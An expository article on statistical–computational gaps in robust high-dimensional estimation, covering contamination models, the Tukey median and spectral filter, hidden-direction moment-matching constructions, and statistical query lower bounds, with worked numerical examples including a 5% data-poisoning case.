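# Statistical–computational gaps in robust estimation and learning

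## Robust estimation and the two limits on it

Robust estimation is the branch of statistics that deals with data in which a small part does not fit the assumed model. That part may be a few natural outliers in a biological dataset, or false examples that someone has added to a machine learning system's training data (data poisoning). Since the 1960s, statisticians have mainly studied how close an estimate can come to the truth when, say, one observation in a hundred is worthless, and they have found this limit for most basic tasks. But an estimator that reaches the limit may be too slow to use. There is a second limit on how accurate an estimate can be if an algorithm must compute it from the same data in reasonable time, and for a number of tasks this limit appears to be stricter than the first.

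The standard example is estimating the mean of a Gaussian. Each clean data point, or inlier, is a vector of d numbers drawn from N(μ, I), so its coordinates are independent and normal with variance 1. The task is to estimate the unknown mean μ from N points, with error measured in Euclidean distance. If all the points are inliers, the sample average has error of about √(d/N), and no other estimator improves on that by more than a constant factor. The problem becomes harder when a fraction ε of the points are outliers.

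### What the adversary may change

The results depend on how a theorem defines "bad" data. The textbook chapter *Introduction to Robust Statistics* sorts models of corruption by whether the adversary adds points, removes them, or does both.

Under additive contamination, which goes back to Peter Huber in the 1960s, each observation comes from the clean distribution D with probability 1−ε and from some other distribution E with probability ε, so the data follow the mixture (1−ε)D + εE. The statistician doesn't know what E is or which points came from it.

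Under total-variation contamination, the data may follow any distribution within total variation distance ε of D. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between their probabilities for any one event. The adversary can therefore remove up to an ε fraction of the clean distribution and add something else in its place. Removal alone does fairly limited harm because it cannot create extreme values. It matters more when combined with addition, because the adversary can delete clean points to hide the points it adds.

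In an even stronger version, the adversary looks at the N clean samples and then replaces εN of them as it likes. Most algorithms in this field, including the filter below, still work against this adversary.

The sample average fails under all of these models except pure removal, because one point at distance R from the rest moves it by about R/N, and the adversary can make R arbitrarily large. In one dimension, the median avoids this problem. If a fraction ε of the points is bad, the median of the whole set still lies between two quantiles of the clean points that are close to the middle. For a Gaussian, this puts it within about 2.5ε standard deviations of μ, as the University of Washington's *Lecture 1* (2025) calculates for additive corruption. No estimator, in any dimension and with any amount of data, can guarantee an error below a constant times ε for a Gaussian mean. The median's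 error is therefore optimal up to a constant factor, and an error of order ε is the benchmark for everything that follows.

The obvious extension of the median to many dimensions, taking the median of each coordinate separately, becomes less accurate as the dimension d grows. It gives an error of order ε in every coordinate, which adds up to order ε√d in Euclidean distance. With one bad point in a hundred and d = 10,000, that is one standard deviation, a hundred times the floor.

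### Three estimators

Another approach, pruning, discards every point that lies far from the rest and averages what remains. This removes extreme outliers but can't do much more, because in high dimensions the clean points are themselves far from their mean. The squared distance of a Gaussian point from μ is a sum of d squared coordinates and stays close to d, so practically all the clean data lie in a thin shell of radius √d. A cut-off below √d would discard the clean data. The adversary can therefore place all its points at distance √d in a single direction, where no distance test can separate them from the clean data. This moves the average by ε√d, so pruning is no better than the coordinate-wise median.

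Hopkins and Li (2019), in *How Hard is Robust Mean Estimation?*, give a larger error bound for pruning, √(εd), and apply it to Gaussian data as well. That rate is natural under the weaker assumption that the clean data have bounded variance in every direction. Clean points may then lie as far out as √(d/ε), so the pruning cut-off must be at least that far out, and a fraction ε of bad points at that distance shifts the average by √(εd). For Gaussian data the sharper bound is ε√d, which also grows with the dimension.

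The Tukey median avoids this because it does not use distances in the full space. A point's depth is the smallest fraction of the data contained in any half-space whose boundary passes through it, and the Tukey median is the point of greatest depth. The University of Washington's *Lecture 3* (2025) sketches why this works. Every half-space whose boundary passes through the true mean μ contains about half the clean points, and the adversary can remove at most a fraction ε, so μ has depth at least ½ − ε. For a point at distance r from μ, the half-space bounded there and facing directly away from μ contains only a fraction Φ(−r) of the clean data, where Φ is the normal distribution function, and the adversary can add at most ε. Once r exceeds a modest multiple of ε, this sum is below ½ − ε, so the point has lower depth than μ. The Tukey median must therefore lie within O(ε), or a constant times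 ε, of the true mean. About d/ε² samples are enough for the argument to hold in all directions at once, and about that many are necessary for an error of ε even without corruption.

So the floor can be reached without extra data, but the computation is hard. Finding the Tukey median of an arbitrary set of points is NP-hard, which means that a polynomial-time method for it (one whose running time grows only as a fixed power of the input size) would give polynomial-time methods for a huge class of search problems for which none is known. A variant with the same O(ε) error takes the one-dimensional median along each of a finite set of directions and then looks for a vector consistent with all of them, but the number of directions it needs is exponential in d. Huber wrote of the estimators of his day that "they break down by failing to give a timely answer", and he doubted that theorems would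 help.

*Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2016) gave the first polynomial-time estimators whose error does not depend on the dimension d. One of its methods is a filter, which removes suspect points before averaging. Lai, Rao and Vempala independently reached an error that grows only with the square root of log d.

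Robust estimation of the mean does not require finding every bad point. Bad points scattered in random directions at distance √d may be impossible to tell from clean ones, but their effects on the average largely cancel. Bad points do harm only when they shift the average in a common direction, and this raises the variance in that direction. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) shows this with a short calculation. If a fraction ε of the points moves the average by δ along some direction v, those points must on average lie about δ/ε away from the mean along v. They then add at least ε(δ/ε)² = δ²/ε to the variance in that direction. In the example with d = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, bad points that all sit at distance 100 in one direction are about as far from the mean as clean points are. Yet they move the average by 1 and raise the variance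 along their direction from 1 to about 100.

The direction of greatest variance is the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix, so a computer can find it quickly.

1. Discard points so far from the others that they cannot be clean.
2. Compute the average and the covariance matrix of the points that remain.
3. Find the direction v in which the variance differs most from 1, the value it should have.
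4. If the difference is at most a constant times ε log(1/ε), stop and return the average.
5. Otherwise measure how far each point lies from the average along v. Look for a threshold beyond which there are several times more points than a Gaussian would put there, remove all the points beyond it, and go back to step 2.

A suitable threshold in step 5 always exists, because the variance along v can be too large only if too many points lie far out in that direction. Clean points are a minority of those beyond the threshold, so each round removes more bad points than good ones and moves the set closer to the original clean sample. After a number of rounds proportional to d, up to logarithmic factors, either the variance test passes or no bad points remain. With about d/ε² samples, again up to logarithmic factors, the error is O(ε√log(1/ε)).

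One gentler version, in the University of Washington's *Lecture 5* (2025), assumes only bounded variance and reweights points instead of cutting them at a threshold. It scores each point by its squared distance from the weighted average along v, then reduces the point's weight in proportion to that score. Each round reduces the highest-scoring point's weight to zero, so the procedure must end, and the bad points lose more weight in total than the good ones. The error is O(√ε), which is the best possible rate under bounded variance alone.

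For Gaussian data, the filter's error is larger than the Tukey median's by a factor of √log(1/ε). To see why, suppose the adversary deletes the most extreme fraction ε of the clean points along v, which lowers the variance in that direction by about ε log(1/ε). The adversary can then add bad points that raise the variance by the same amount, returning it to 1, its value for clean data. By the calculation above, those points may move the average by as much as ε√log(1/ε). No test based only on variances can detect this, whatever the threshold in step 4.

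| Estimator | Error for a Gaussian mean | Same at ε = 0.01, d = 10,000 (constants dropped) | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample average | unbounded | unbounded | polynomial |
| Pruning by distance | ε√d | 1 | polynomial |
| Tukey median | ε | 0.01 | exponential in d, for known methods |
| Spectral filter | ε√log(1/ε) | 0.02 | polynomial |

### Gaps in error and gaps in samples

A statistical–computational gap is a difference between the best that any algorithm can achieve from the data and the best that a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve. It comes in two forms, depending on what one holds fixed.

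For a fixed number of samples, the gap appears in the error, as in the last two rows of the table. It is a factor of √log(1/ε), which is about 2 when one point in a hundred is bad and still below 4 when one in a million is. The gap depends on the clean data being exactly Gaussian. If one assumes only that their tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's, the smallest achievable error rises to ε√log(1/ε), which the filter attains. The Tukey median has a smaller error on Gaussian data because the mean and median of a symmetric distribution agree in every direction. The gap is also specific to total-variation contamination, since under additive contamination a more elaborate filter reaches O(ε) in polynomial time. Under these two conditions the gap seems to be real, because a lower bound for a broad class of algorithms matches the filter's error.

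Other assumptions on the clean data lead to wider gaps in error. If the p-th moment is bounded in every direction, for some fixed p ≥ 4, an estimator with unlimited time can reach an error of order ε^(1−1/p). According to the University of Washington's *Lecture 18* (December 2025), a list of open problems, all known efficient algorithms reach only order √ε without further assumptions. For p = 4 and ε = 0.01, these errors are about 0.03 and 0.1, ignoring constant factors.

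If the error is fixed instead, the gap is in the number of samples. *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart, 2017) defines a statistical–computational tradeoff this way and studies it in two robust problems, one of which is estimating a sparse mean. Suppose that at most s of the d coordinates of μ are nonzero, with s well below √d, and that the target accuracy is a constant such as 1/10. On clean data, about s log d samples suffice, and a truncated version of the sample average, which is simple and fast, succeeds with that many. If a small fraction of the data is corrupted, s log d samples still suffice for an algorithm with unlimited time, but the known polynomial-time algorithms need about s² log d, which is 100 times as many when s = 100, ignoring constants.

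Estimating a covariance matrix to a fixed accuracy in its worst direction shows the same pattern. About d samples are enough in principle, with or without corruption, while the known fast robust methods use about d².

In both examples, the clean problem has no gap. Contamination does not raise the number of samples the task requires in principle, but it seems to raise the number a fast algorithm requires. The difference between the two forms of gap matters to someone defending a dataset, because more data will close a gap in samples. If the lower bounds are right, it will not close a gap in error of the kind in the table, at least until there is too much data for a polynomial-time algorithm to read.

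### Why the evidence for hardness is indirect

All this assumes that certain efficient algorithms do not exist, which nobody has proved. The University of Washington lecture on open problems explains why a proof is difficult, using a problem called planted clique. Take a random graph on n vertices in which each pair is joined with probability ½, and add a clique, a set of vertices that are all joined to one another. An exhaustive search can detect the clique once it has somewhat more than 2 log₂ n vertices, but the known polynomial-time algorithms need about √n. If P equalled NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly, a fast search would find the smaller cliques too. A proof that planted clique is hard would therefore also prove P ≠ NP. It would have to prove more than that, because the hardness must hold for typical random graphs and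 not just for the worst ones. The lecture describes the field as "not particularly close" to such a proof.

The slow robust estimators search for a point, or a subset of the data, that passes a stated test. If P = NP, these searches would be fast too.

The NP-hardness of computing the Tukey median does not imply that robust estimation is computationally hard. The theorem applies to arbitrary sets of points, whereas in robust estimation all but a fraction ε of the points come from a Gaussian. It also concerns only one estimator. Another procedure might reach the same error with less computation, as happens under additive contamination.

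Researchers offer three kinds of evidence in place of a proof. The first is a lower bound for a whole class of algorithms. The most important class here is statistical query algorithms, which have no access to individual samples and receive only averages of chosen functions, accurate to within a stated tolerance. The spectral filter and most other known methods for these problems can be run this way. Another class is low-degree tests, which decide between two distributions by the value of a low-degree polynomial in the data. Lower bounds of this kind need no unproved assumption, but they do not apply to algorithms outside the class.

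Researchers may also show that a family of convex programs fails. Convex programs are optimisation problems that a computer can solve efficiently. The most important family, sum-of-squares, is indexed by degree, and a higher degree makes the program stronger but slower. Researchers then prove that every program up to a certain degree fails on some corrupted dataset. This result is also unconditional, but it covers only that family.

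The remaining kind is a reduction, which shows that a fast algorithm for the robust task would yield a fast algorithm for another problem believed to be hard, such as planted clique. A reduction applies to every algorithm, but it is only as convincing as the belief that the other problem is hard. Reductions from NP-hard problems would be the most convincing, but Hopkins and Li point out that in learning theory they often produce input distributions too contrived for any statistician to assume. Robust estimation may be better placed than most statistical problems in this respect, and the lecture on open problems offers some hope of deriving its hardness directly from standard assumptions.

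Hopkins and Li divide the field differently. They group convex programs with statistical queries as restricted classes of algorithms, and separate reductions from worst-case problems from reductions that start with random instances. There is a case for keeping convex programs separate, because statistical-query lower bounds restrict the number and precision of queries but not the time taken to process the answers. For data with bounded p-th moments, such bounds therefore can't provide evidence of hardness. A known algorithm reaches the optimal error ε^(1−1/p) with a polynomial number of queries of moderate precision, but in every implementation that Hopkins and Li are aware of, it then takes exponential time to process the answers. Any evidence that this processing is hard must therefore come from convex programs or from a reduction.

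## How corruption can hide in one unknown direction

Proving that a whole class of algorithms fails requires data on which they all fail. In robust estimation, nearly all such proofs use data that are Gaussian in every direction except one, and the algorithm is not given that direction.

### One exceptional direction

Let v be a unit vector in d dimensions and A a distribution on the real line. Each data point is x = ξv + z, where ξ is drawn from A and z is independent standard Gaussian noise in the d − 1 directions perpendicular to v. The algorithm may be given A but not v.

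Statisticians call finding v from N such points non-Gaussian component analysis. Blanchard and colleagues introduced it in 2006 to look for interesting directions in high-dimensional data. Lower bounds usually concern the easier task of deciding whether the points come from such a distribution or from the standard Gaussian N(0, I). An algorithm that finds v can also make this decision, by projecting fresh points onto the direction it returns and checking whether they follow A. So if the decision is hard, finding v is hard too.

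The choice of A introduces the outliers. Suppose A lies within total variation distance ε of N(δ, 1), a one-dimensional Gaussian with mean δ. The data are exactly Gaussian in the other d − 1 directions, so their full distribution lies within ε of N(δv, I). They are therefore a valid input for robust mean estimation, where the true distribution is a Gaussian with mean δv and an adversary has corrupted a fraction ε of the data.

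*Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (Diakonikolas, Karmalkar and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to connect the two problems. Suppose A also resembles N(0, 1) so closely that no fast algorithm can tell the corrupted sample from a sample of N(0, I). A robust estimator must return something near 0 for the N(0, I) sample and something near δv for the corrupted one. If its error is below δ/2, the length of its answer shows which sample it received, so no fast estimator can have an error that small.

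Covariance estimation is similar. The clean points have an unusual variance along v, and the adversary adds points that bring it back to 1. Other choices of A give hard cases of seemingly unrelated problems, such as separating a mixture of Gaussians. *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (2026) shows that regression has the same structure, because among points with the same response, the predictors are Gaussian except along the vector of regression coefficients.

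### Why matching moments hides the direction

How well v is hidden depends on the moments of A, which are the averages of ξ, ξ², ξ³ and so on. For a standard Gaussian, the first six are 0, 1, 0, 3, 0 and 15. Let k be the order of the first moment in which A differs from the standard Gaussian, and let λ be the size of the difference.

The projection of the data onto any unit vector u is cξ + √(1 − c²)·g, where c = u·v and g is a standard Gaussian variable independent of ξ. The ℓ-th moment of this projection depends only on the first ℓ moments of ξ, which match those of a standard Gaussian when ℓ < k. So the moments of order 1 to k − 1 are exactly Gaussian in every direction, including v.

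The same holds for the moment tensors. The moment tensor of order ℓ is a table of the averages of all products of ℓ coordinates. For data with mean zero, the tensor of order 2 is the covariance matrix. Every moment tensor of order below k is the same as for a pure Gaussian, so computing these tensors gives an algorithm no information about v, however many samples it has.

The direction first has an effect at order k. The k-th moment along u differs from the Gaussian value by λcᵏ, and the moment tensor differs from the Gaussian one by λ times the products of k coordinates of v. This difference is spread over dᵏ entries. A typical coordinate of v has size 1/√d, so a typical entry changes by only λ/d^(k/2). The sampling error of an average over N points is about 1/√N, so for fixed λ, one needs about dᵏ samples to detect the change in a single entry. This matches the requirement that *Non-Gaussian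 Component Analysis via Lattice Basis Reduction* (2021) gives for a plain moment computation.

It is easy to construct a distribution that shares many moments with a Gaussian without being one. Let ξ be 0 with probability 2/3, and √3 or −√3 with probability 1/6 each. The odd moments vanish by symmetry, the second moment is 3·(1/3) = 1 and the fourth is 9·(1/3) = 3, all as for a standard Gaussian. The sixth moment is the first that differs, at 9 instead of 15. In general, as Diakonikolas and colleagues showed in 2017, a distribution on m suitably chosen points can match the first 2m − 1 moments.

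Dudeja and Hsu (2022), in *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs in Tensor PCA and Related Problems via Communication Complexity*, smooth the points by multiplying ξ by a factor γ below 1 and adding independent Gaussian noise of variance 1 − γ², which preserves the matched moments. When γ is close to 1, the resulting distribution in d dimensions is a stack of thin layers perpendicular to the unknown direction v. The smoothing matters because lattice algorithms can find v from about d samples when A is exactly discrete.

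Another method, used in *Gaussian Partitioning for Reliable Learning of Multi-Index Models* (2026), cuts off a small piece of a Gaussian's tail, which changes its moments, and then adjusts the density on an interval around zero to restore them. The adjustment is small enough that the density never becomes negative.

*Polynomial Time and Sample Complexity for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (2017) describes agreement in all third and fourth moments as a condition that is stringent even in one dimension and that real data are expected to violate. An adversary, however, can choose the corrupted points so that the moments agree.

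### Ways to look for it

Projecting the data onto random lines and testing whether each projection looks normal fails because a random unit vector u is nearly perpendicular to v. In d dimensions, u·v is typically about 1/√d in size. The 2017 paper by Diakonikolas and colleagues bounds how far the projected data can be from N(0, 1) in chi-squared divergence, which is the average squared relative difference between two densities. The divergence of the projected data is at most (u·v)^(2k) times that of A, and this factor is about 1/dᵏ for a typical random line. The expected number of random draws needed to find a line close to v is exponential in d.

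A systematic search needs fewer samples. Dudeja and Hsu use a net, a finite set of directions such that every direction is close to one of them. For each direction w in the net, their estimator averages the k-th powers of the projected data, after capping the largest values so that a few points don't dominate. It then finds the unit vector u that best fits all these averages at once, given that the excess along w should be λ(u·w)ᵏ. For any one direction, the chance of a misleading average falls exponentially with N. The number of directions is exponential in d, so N only needs to grow in proportion to d for all the averages to be reliable.

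The net can be impractically large, with as many as (3/r)ᵈ members if every direction must be within r of one. For r = ½ and d = 10,000, this number has more than 7,700 digits.

About d samples are also necessary, as long as A is not too far from Gaussian in chi-squared divergence. The 2017 paper proves this for any A with mean zero, and *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (2026) uses a similar bound. Matching more moments makes v much harder to compute but barely changes the number of samples needed to identify it in principle, which is why the construction is so useful for proving gaps.

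A spectral method, which estimates v from the leading eigenvector of a matrix, lies between the net search and the plain moment computation. For even k, Dudeja and Hsu compute a version of the covariance matrix in which each point x has weight (‖x‖² − d)^((k−2)/2), then subtract the matrix a Gaussian would give. On average, the difference is λvvᵀ, up to sign. Its d² entries pool information from the whole order-k tensor, so the method doesn't have to estimate the tensor's entries one by one. This reduces the sample requirement to about d^(k/2), up to logarithmic factors.

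| Method | Samples, for fixed λ | Same for k = 4, d = 10,000 | Running time for fixed k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search over a net | d | 10⁴ | exponential in d |
| Spectral method | d^(k/2) | 10⁸ | polynomial |
| Tensor entries one by one | dᵏ | 10¹⁶ | polynomial |

If A differs from a Gaussian in its variance, then k = 2 and the spectral method needs about d samples, so there is no gap. A gap appears at k = 3 and grows with each additional matching moment. Dudeja and Hsu conjecture that, when A has a smooth enough density, the whole range between d and d^(k/2) samples is hard for polynomial-time algorithms. The lower bounds for statistical queries and sum-of-squares programs support this conjecture.

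The exponent k/2 does not hold for every A. *PTF Testing Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2025) studies tests that compare a polynomial in the data with a threshold. For one specially chosen A with m matching moments, it gives such a test that needs only about d^(m/4) samples, which for large k is roughly the square root of the spectral method's requirement. The polynomial has degree about log d, so evaluating it directly takes somewhat more than polynomial time. *Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery* (2026) shows that in a related problem, where a low-dimensional subspace is hidden in the data, many moments can match without making the problem hard. Moment matching makes methods that rely on low moments fail, but it does not by itself imply that every fast algorithm fails.

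### An example with 5% poison

Suppose the clean data has mean zero, with variance 0.2 along a direction v and variance 1 in every direction orthogonal to v. An adversary who knows v adds poisoned points until they make up 5% of the data. Half of these points come from a Gaussian centred at +t along v and half from one centred at −t, both with variance 1 in every direction.

The adversary wants the total variance along v to be 1. The clean points contribute 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19. A poisoned point has mean square t² + 1 along v, so the poison contributes 0.05 × (t² + 1). The two contributions sum to 1 when t² = 15.2, or t ≈ 3.9.

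The mean and third moment are zero because the two halves of the poison balance, so the mixture matches a standard Gaussian in its first three moments. The covariance matrix of the corrupted data is the identity, apart from sampling error, so the spectral filter stops at once and removes nothing. Estimating the covariance from these data then gives a variance of 1 along v, five times the true value. In 2017, Diakonikolas and colleagues based their lower bound for robust covariance estimation on almost the same mixture.

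The fourth moment is the lowest-order moment along v that differs from a standard Gaussian's. A Gaussian with variance 0.2 has fourth moment 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, and a unit-variance Gaussian centred at ±t has fourth moment t⁴ + 6t² + 3 ≈ 325. The mixture's fourth moment is therefore 0.95 × 0.12 + 0.05 × 325 ≈ 16.4, compared with 3 for a standard Gaussian, so k = 4 and λ ≈ 16.4 − 3 = 13.4.

Someone who knew v could detect this large difference with a few hundred points. When v is unknown, one can use the spectral method, which for k = 4 weights each point x by ‖x‖² − d. Points far out along v are slightly longer than average, so they get slightly more weight. The weighted covariance is 2 in every direction for pure Gaussian data, but here it is about 15.4 along v and 2 in every perpendicular direction. With d = 10,000, however, the other 9,999 coordinates make each point's weight fluctuate by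 about √(2d) ≈ 141, and this noise hides the difference along v until the number of samples is of order d².

With d = 10,000, the net search needs on the order of 10,000 points and the spectral method on the order of 100 million. These figures come from growth rates, which leave out constants that matter at this size. The spectral method's requirement also falls as λ² grows, and λ² is about 180 here, so a rough calculation suggests that the method would begin to work at around a million points. The lower bounds are weaker too. The bound for statistical queries divides d² by the chi-squared divergence of A from N(0, 1), which is about 5,000 in this example, so the number of samples it proves necessary is at most about 20,000.

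Corrupting a smaller fraction of the data would make the corruption easier for the spectral method to detect. If the adversary controls only 1% of the data, those points must still make up the same missing variance, which puts them at t ≈ 8.9. The fourth moment then rises to about 68, so the method needs fewer samples.

At 5%, no single point looks odd to someone who doesn't know v. Since v could be any direction, the only informative feature of one point is its length. A poisoned point's squared length is on average 16 greater than a clean one's, but both vary by about 141 from point to point. Pairs of points don't help much either, because two poisoned points on the same side have an average inner product of 15.2, while the inner product of unrelated points varies by about 100 around zero.

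The first three moments of the whole dataset are exactly Gaussian in every direction, so more data would not reveal anything odd in them. Along a typical random direction, even the fourth moment differs from the Gaussian value of 3 by only about 13.4/d², or roughly one part in 20 million.

The distribution is nevertheless far from Gaussian. Along v, 79% of the data lie within 0.61 of zero, compared with 46% for a standard Gaussian, and about 4% lie beyond ±2.9, compared with 0.4% for a Gaussian. The total variation distance between the poisoned distribution and N(0, I) is about 0.37. If a single point were equally likely to come from either distribution, someone who knew v could guess its source correctly 68% of the time.

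## Statistical query lower bounds

The random projections, moment tensors and weighted covariance matrices of the previous section all use the data only to compute averages. In the 1990s Michael Kearns formalized this restriction as the statistical query (SQ) model, a simple way to design learning algorithms that tolerate mislabelled examples. *A General Characterization of the Statistical Query Complexity* (2016) points out that lower bounds in this model are information-theoretic. They limit what an algorithm can learn from the answers to its queries, however fast the computer is.

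### The oracle and its tolerance

An SQ algorithm gets its averages from an oracle. The standard oracle, STAT(τ), accepts any function f with values between −1 and 1 and returns a number within a tolerance τ of the mean of f(x), where x is drawn at random from the data distribution. The oracle may return any number in that range, even the least helpful one, and the proofs of lower bounds depend on this.

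Averaging f over N sample points can simulate the oracle. The average has a standard deviation of at most 1/√N, so about 1/τ² points bring the error down to τ. A tolerance of 0.01 requires about 10,000 points, and a tolerance of 0.001 about a million. The same points can be reused for many queries chosen in advance, because the required N grows only logarithmically with the number of queries.

An SQ algorithm takes at least as many steps as it makes queries, and the finest tolerance it uses determines how many samples it needs. A typical SQ lower bound shows that an algorithm must either make a huge number of queries or make at least one with a very fine tolerance.

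### Which methods fit the model

Feldman, Grigorescu and colleagues (2012) extended Kearns's model from labelled examples to any problem about an unknown distribution in *Statistical Algorithms and a Lower Bound for Detecting Planted Cliques*. They observed that most algorithms for random data either fit the model already or have a close counterpart that does. For data with mean zero, the (i, j) entry of the covariance matrix is the average of xᵢxⱼ, so about d² queries can estimate the matrix for a spectral method, once extreme points are cut off to keep the query functions bounded. Moment tensors can be estimated the same way. The gradient of an average loss is the average of the gradients at single points, so each step of gradient descent takes one query per coordinate.

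The spectral filter is harder to implement with statistical queries because it deletes points and then recomputes averages over those that remain. Diakonikolas and colleagues explained in 2017 how to run it without seeing any points. Each round has an explicit rule, such as "reject x if it lies more than a certain distance from the average along v". The SQ version stores these rules and computes averages over the points that pass all of them. To average f(x), it queries the mean of f(x) with rejected points counted as zero, then divides by the queried probability that a point passes. The rules reject only a fraction O(ε) of the distribution, so this probability stays close to 1 and the division loses little precision.

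Feldman and colleagues knew of only one algorithm that provably has no SQ counterpart, Gaussian elimination modulo 2. Suppose each example is a random string of d bits, labeled by whether the number of ones in some unknown subset of positions is odd or even. Each example gives a linear equation, and Gaussian elimination can find the subset quickly from about d of them, but Kearns showed that an SQ algorithm needs exponentially many queries. The lattice algorithms of the previous section also lie outside the SQ model. Both methods rely on exact algebraic relations in the data and fail with a little noise.

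Sum-of-squares programs don't fit the statistical query model either. According to *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (2025), a survey of evidence for hardness in statistics, this is because their constraints refer to individual samples, which the oracle never provides.

The survey also urges caution about methods that do fit the SQ framework. People often cite SQ lower bounds as proof that gradient descent fails on some task, but strictly these bounds show only that its usual analysis can't succeed there. That analysis assumes only that each gradient is accurate to within some tolerance, so it allows for deliberately misleading errors, whereas real sampling errors are random. Feldman and colleagues partly addressed this objection by studying an oracle that evaluates a yes-or-no function on one fresh random point and returns the result. They proved that an algorithm using m such results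 gains almost nothing over one that makes m queries to an oracle with roughly the accuracy of m samples. The lower bounds therefore also hold when answers come from real samples, as long as each answer uses a new point, but they do not formally cover algorithms that reuse points.

### How many directions one query can expose

The 2017 proof applies this model to the hidden-direction data of the previous section. P_v denotes the distribution that follows A along the unit vector v and is standard Gaussian in every perpendicular direction. An algorithm that does not know v has access to P_v through the oracle and must output a distribution close to it.

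Suppose the oracle answers every query as if the data came from N(0, I). For a query f, this answer is valid as long as the mean of f under P_v is within τ of its mean under N(0, I). If the two means differ by more than τ, we say that f exposes v. Until some query exposes the true direction, the answers are the same as for Gaussian data, so they contain no information about v. The number of queries an algorithm needs therefore depends on how many directions a single query can expose.

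Let r_v(x) be the ratio of the density of P_v to the Gaussian density at x, minus 1. The mean of f under P_v minus its mean under the Gaussian is then the Gaussian average of f(x)·r_v(x). The pairwise correlation of P_v and P_v′ is the Gaussian average of r_v(x)·r_v′(x). When v = v′, this correlation is the chi-squared divergence of A from N(0, 1), written χ².

Take a finite family of directions in which any two distinct members have correlation at most γ in absolute value, and each member has correlation at most β with itself. Suppose f exposes M of these directions.

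1. For each exposed v, the average of f·r_v exceeds τ in absolute value. Give each r_v a plus or minus sign that makes its average positive, and add them all up. The average of f times this signed sum is greater than Mτ.
2. Since f never exceeds 1 in absolute value, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the same quantity by the square root of the average of the signed sum squared.
3. Expanding the square gives M terms of size at most β and fewer than M² terms of size at most γ. Hence M²τ² < Mβ + M²γ.
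4. If τ² = 2γ, this simplifies to M < β/γ.

A query with that tolerance exposes fewer than β/γ directions, however the algorithm chooses it, so exposing all S members of the family takes about Sγ/β queries. The SQ dimension of a problem, for given γ and β, is the size of the largest such family, not counting members for which one fixed output would be correct. In the extreme case of parities, any two of the 2^d problems have correlation 0 and each has correlation 1 with itself, so a query of tolerance τ exposes at most 1/τ² of them.

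### Why two hidden directions are almost uncorrelated

It remains to find a large family with a small γ, which the matching moments make possible. Diakonikolas and colleagues expand A in Hermite polynomials. After the constant 1, the first four are x, x² − 1, x³ − 3x and x⁴ − 6x² + 3. Under the standard Gaussian, all the polynomials after the constant have mean zero, and no two are correlated. With each of them scaled to have variance 1, the density of A divided by the Gaussian density equals 1 plus their sum with coefficients a₁, a₂ and so on. The coefficient aᵢ is the average of the i-th scaled polynomial under A, so it depends only on the first i moments of A. If moments 1 to k−1 match the Gaussian's, the coefficients a₁ to aₖ₋₁ are zero. The squares of the remaining coefficients add up to χ².

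As before, the projection of P_v onto a different direction v′ is tξ + √(1−t²)·g, where t = v·v′, ξ follows A, and g is Gaussian noise. The Ornstein–Uhlenbeck operator maps the distribution of ξ to the distribution of this sum. It shrinks ξ and adds noise, so fine detail disappears first. The operator multiplies the i-th Hermite coefficient by tⁱ.

The correlation of P_v and P_v′ is therefore the sum of aᵢ²tⁱ over all i ≥ k, and its absolute value is at most |v·v′|ᵏ·χ². In the earlier example with 5% poison, k is 4 and a₄ is 13.4/√24, or about 2.7. Two directions with inner product 0.01 give a correlation of about 7.5 × 10⁻⁸, while each distribution's correlation with itself is about 5,000.

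High-dimensional space has room for a vast number of directions that are nearly perpendicular to one another. For two random unit vectors, the chance that their inner product exceeds t in absolute value is at most 2exp(−dt²/2). With d = 10,000 and t = 0.1, this is about 4 × 10⁻²², so some set of 70 billion directions has no two members less than 84 degrees apart, although only 10,000 directions can be exactly perpendicular. For any constant b between 0 and ½, there are at least 2^Ω(d^b) unit vectors whose pairwise inner products are at most of order d^(b−1/2). (Ω marks a lower bound up to a constant factor, as O marks an upper one.)

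Putting these bounds together, β is χ² and γ is about χ²/d^(k(1/2−b)). Their ratio grows only polynomially in d for fixed k, while the family grows exponentially in a power of d. The theorem, for d larger than some power of k, is that every SQ algorithm must do one of two things:

- make at least 2^Ω(d^(b/2)) queries, which is more than dᵏ, or
- make a query with tolerance at most about √χ² / d^(k(1/4−b/2)).

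The introduction to the 2017 paper gives the tolerance as d^(−k(1/2−b)), without the square root, but the proof does not establish this smaller value.

With the correct tolerance, 1/τ² is about d^(k(1/2−b))/χ². For small b, this is close to d^(k/2), the number of samples that the spectral method of the previous section uses. Searching over a net of directions avoids the need for such a small tolerance by making exponentially many coarse queries. The theorem also requires a finite χ², which excludes the exactly discrete distributions that lattice methods can handle.

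Applications differ only in the choice of A. With a few matching moments, the argument gives the quadratic gaps for sparse means and for covariance matrices. With 2K − 1 matching moments, it shows that learning a mixture of K Gaussians takes d^Ω(K) steps, although about K log d samples suffice in principle for the hard examples. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* and *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination* (2026) also use hidden-direction data for their SQ bounds.

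### The bound for a Gaussian mean

For robust mean estimation, the distribution A must match the first m moments of N(0, 1) and lie within total variation distance ε of N(δ, 1), with δ as large as possible. The construction starts from the density of N(δ, 1) and adds a polynomial p of degree m on the interval [−C, C], leaving the tails unchanged. The m moment conditions, together with the requirement that p integrate to zero over the interval, determine its coefficients.

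In the simplest case, p is a straight line, positive on the left and negative on the right. The adversary deletes clean points on the right and adds the same number on the left until the overall mean is back at 0. By direct calculation, this hides a shift of δ ≈ 0.037 when ε = 0.01 and C = 2.8. The variance then needs only a negligible correction. To match the third moment as well, p must be a cubic, which uses more of the corruption the adversary is allowed and reduces the hidden shift to about 0.028.

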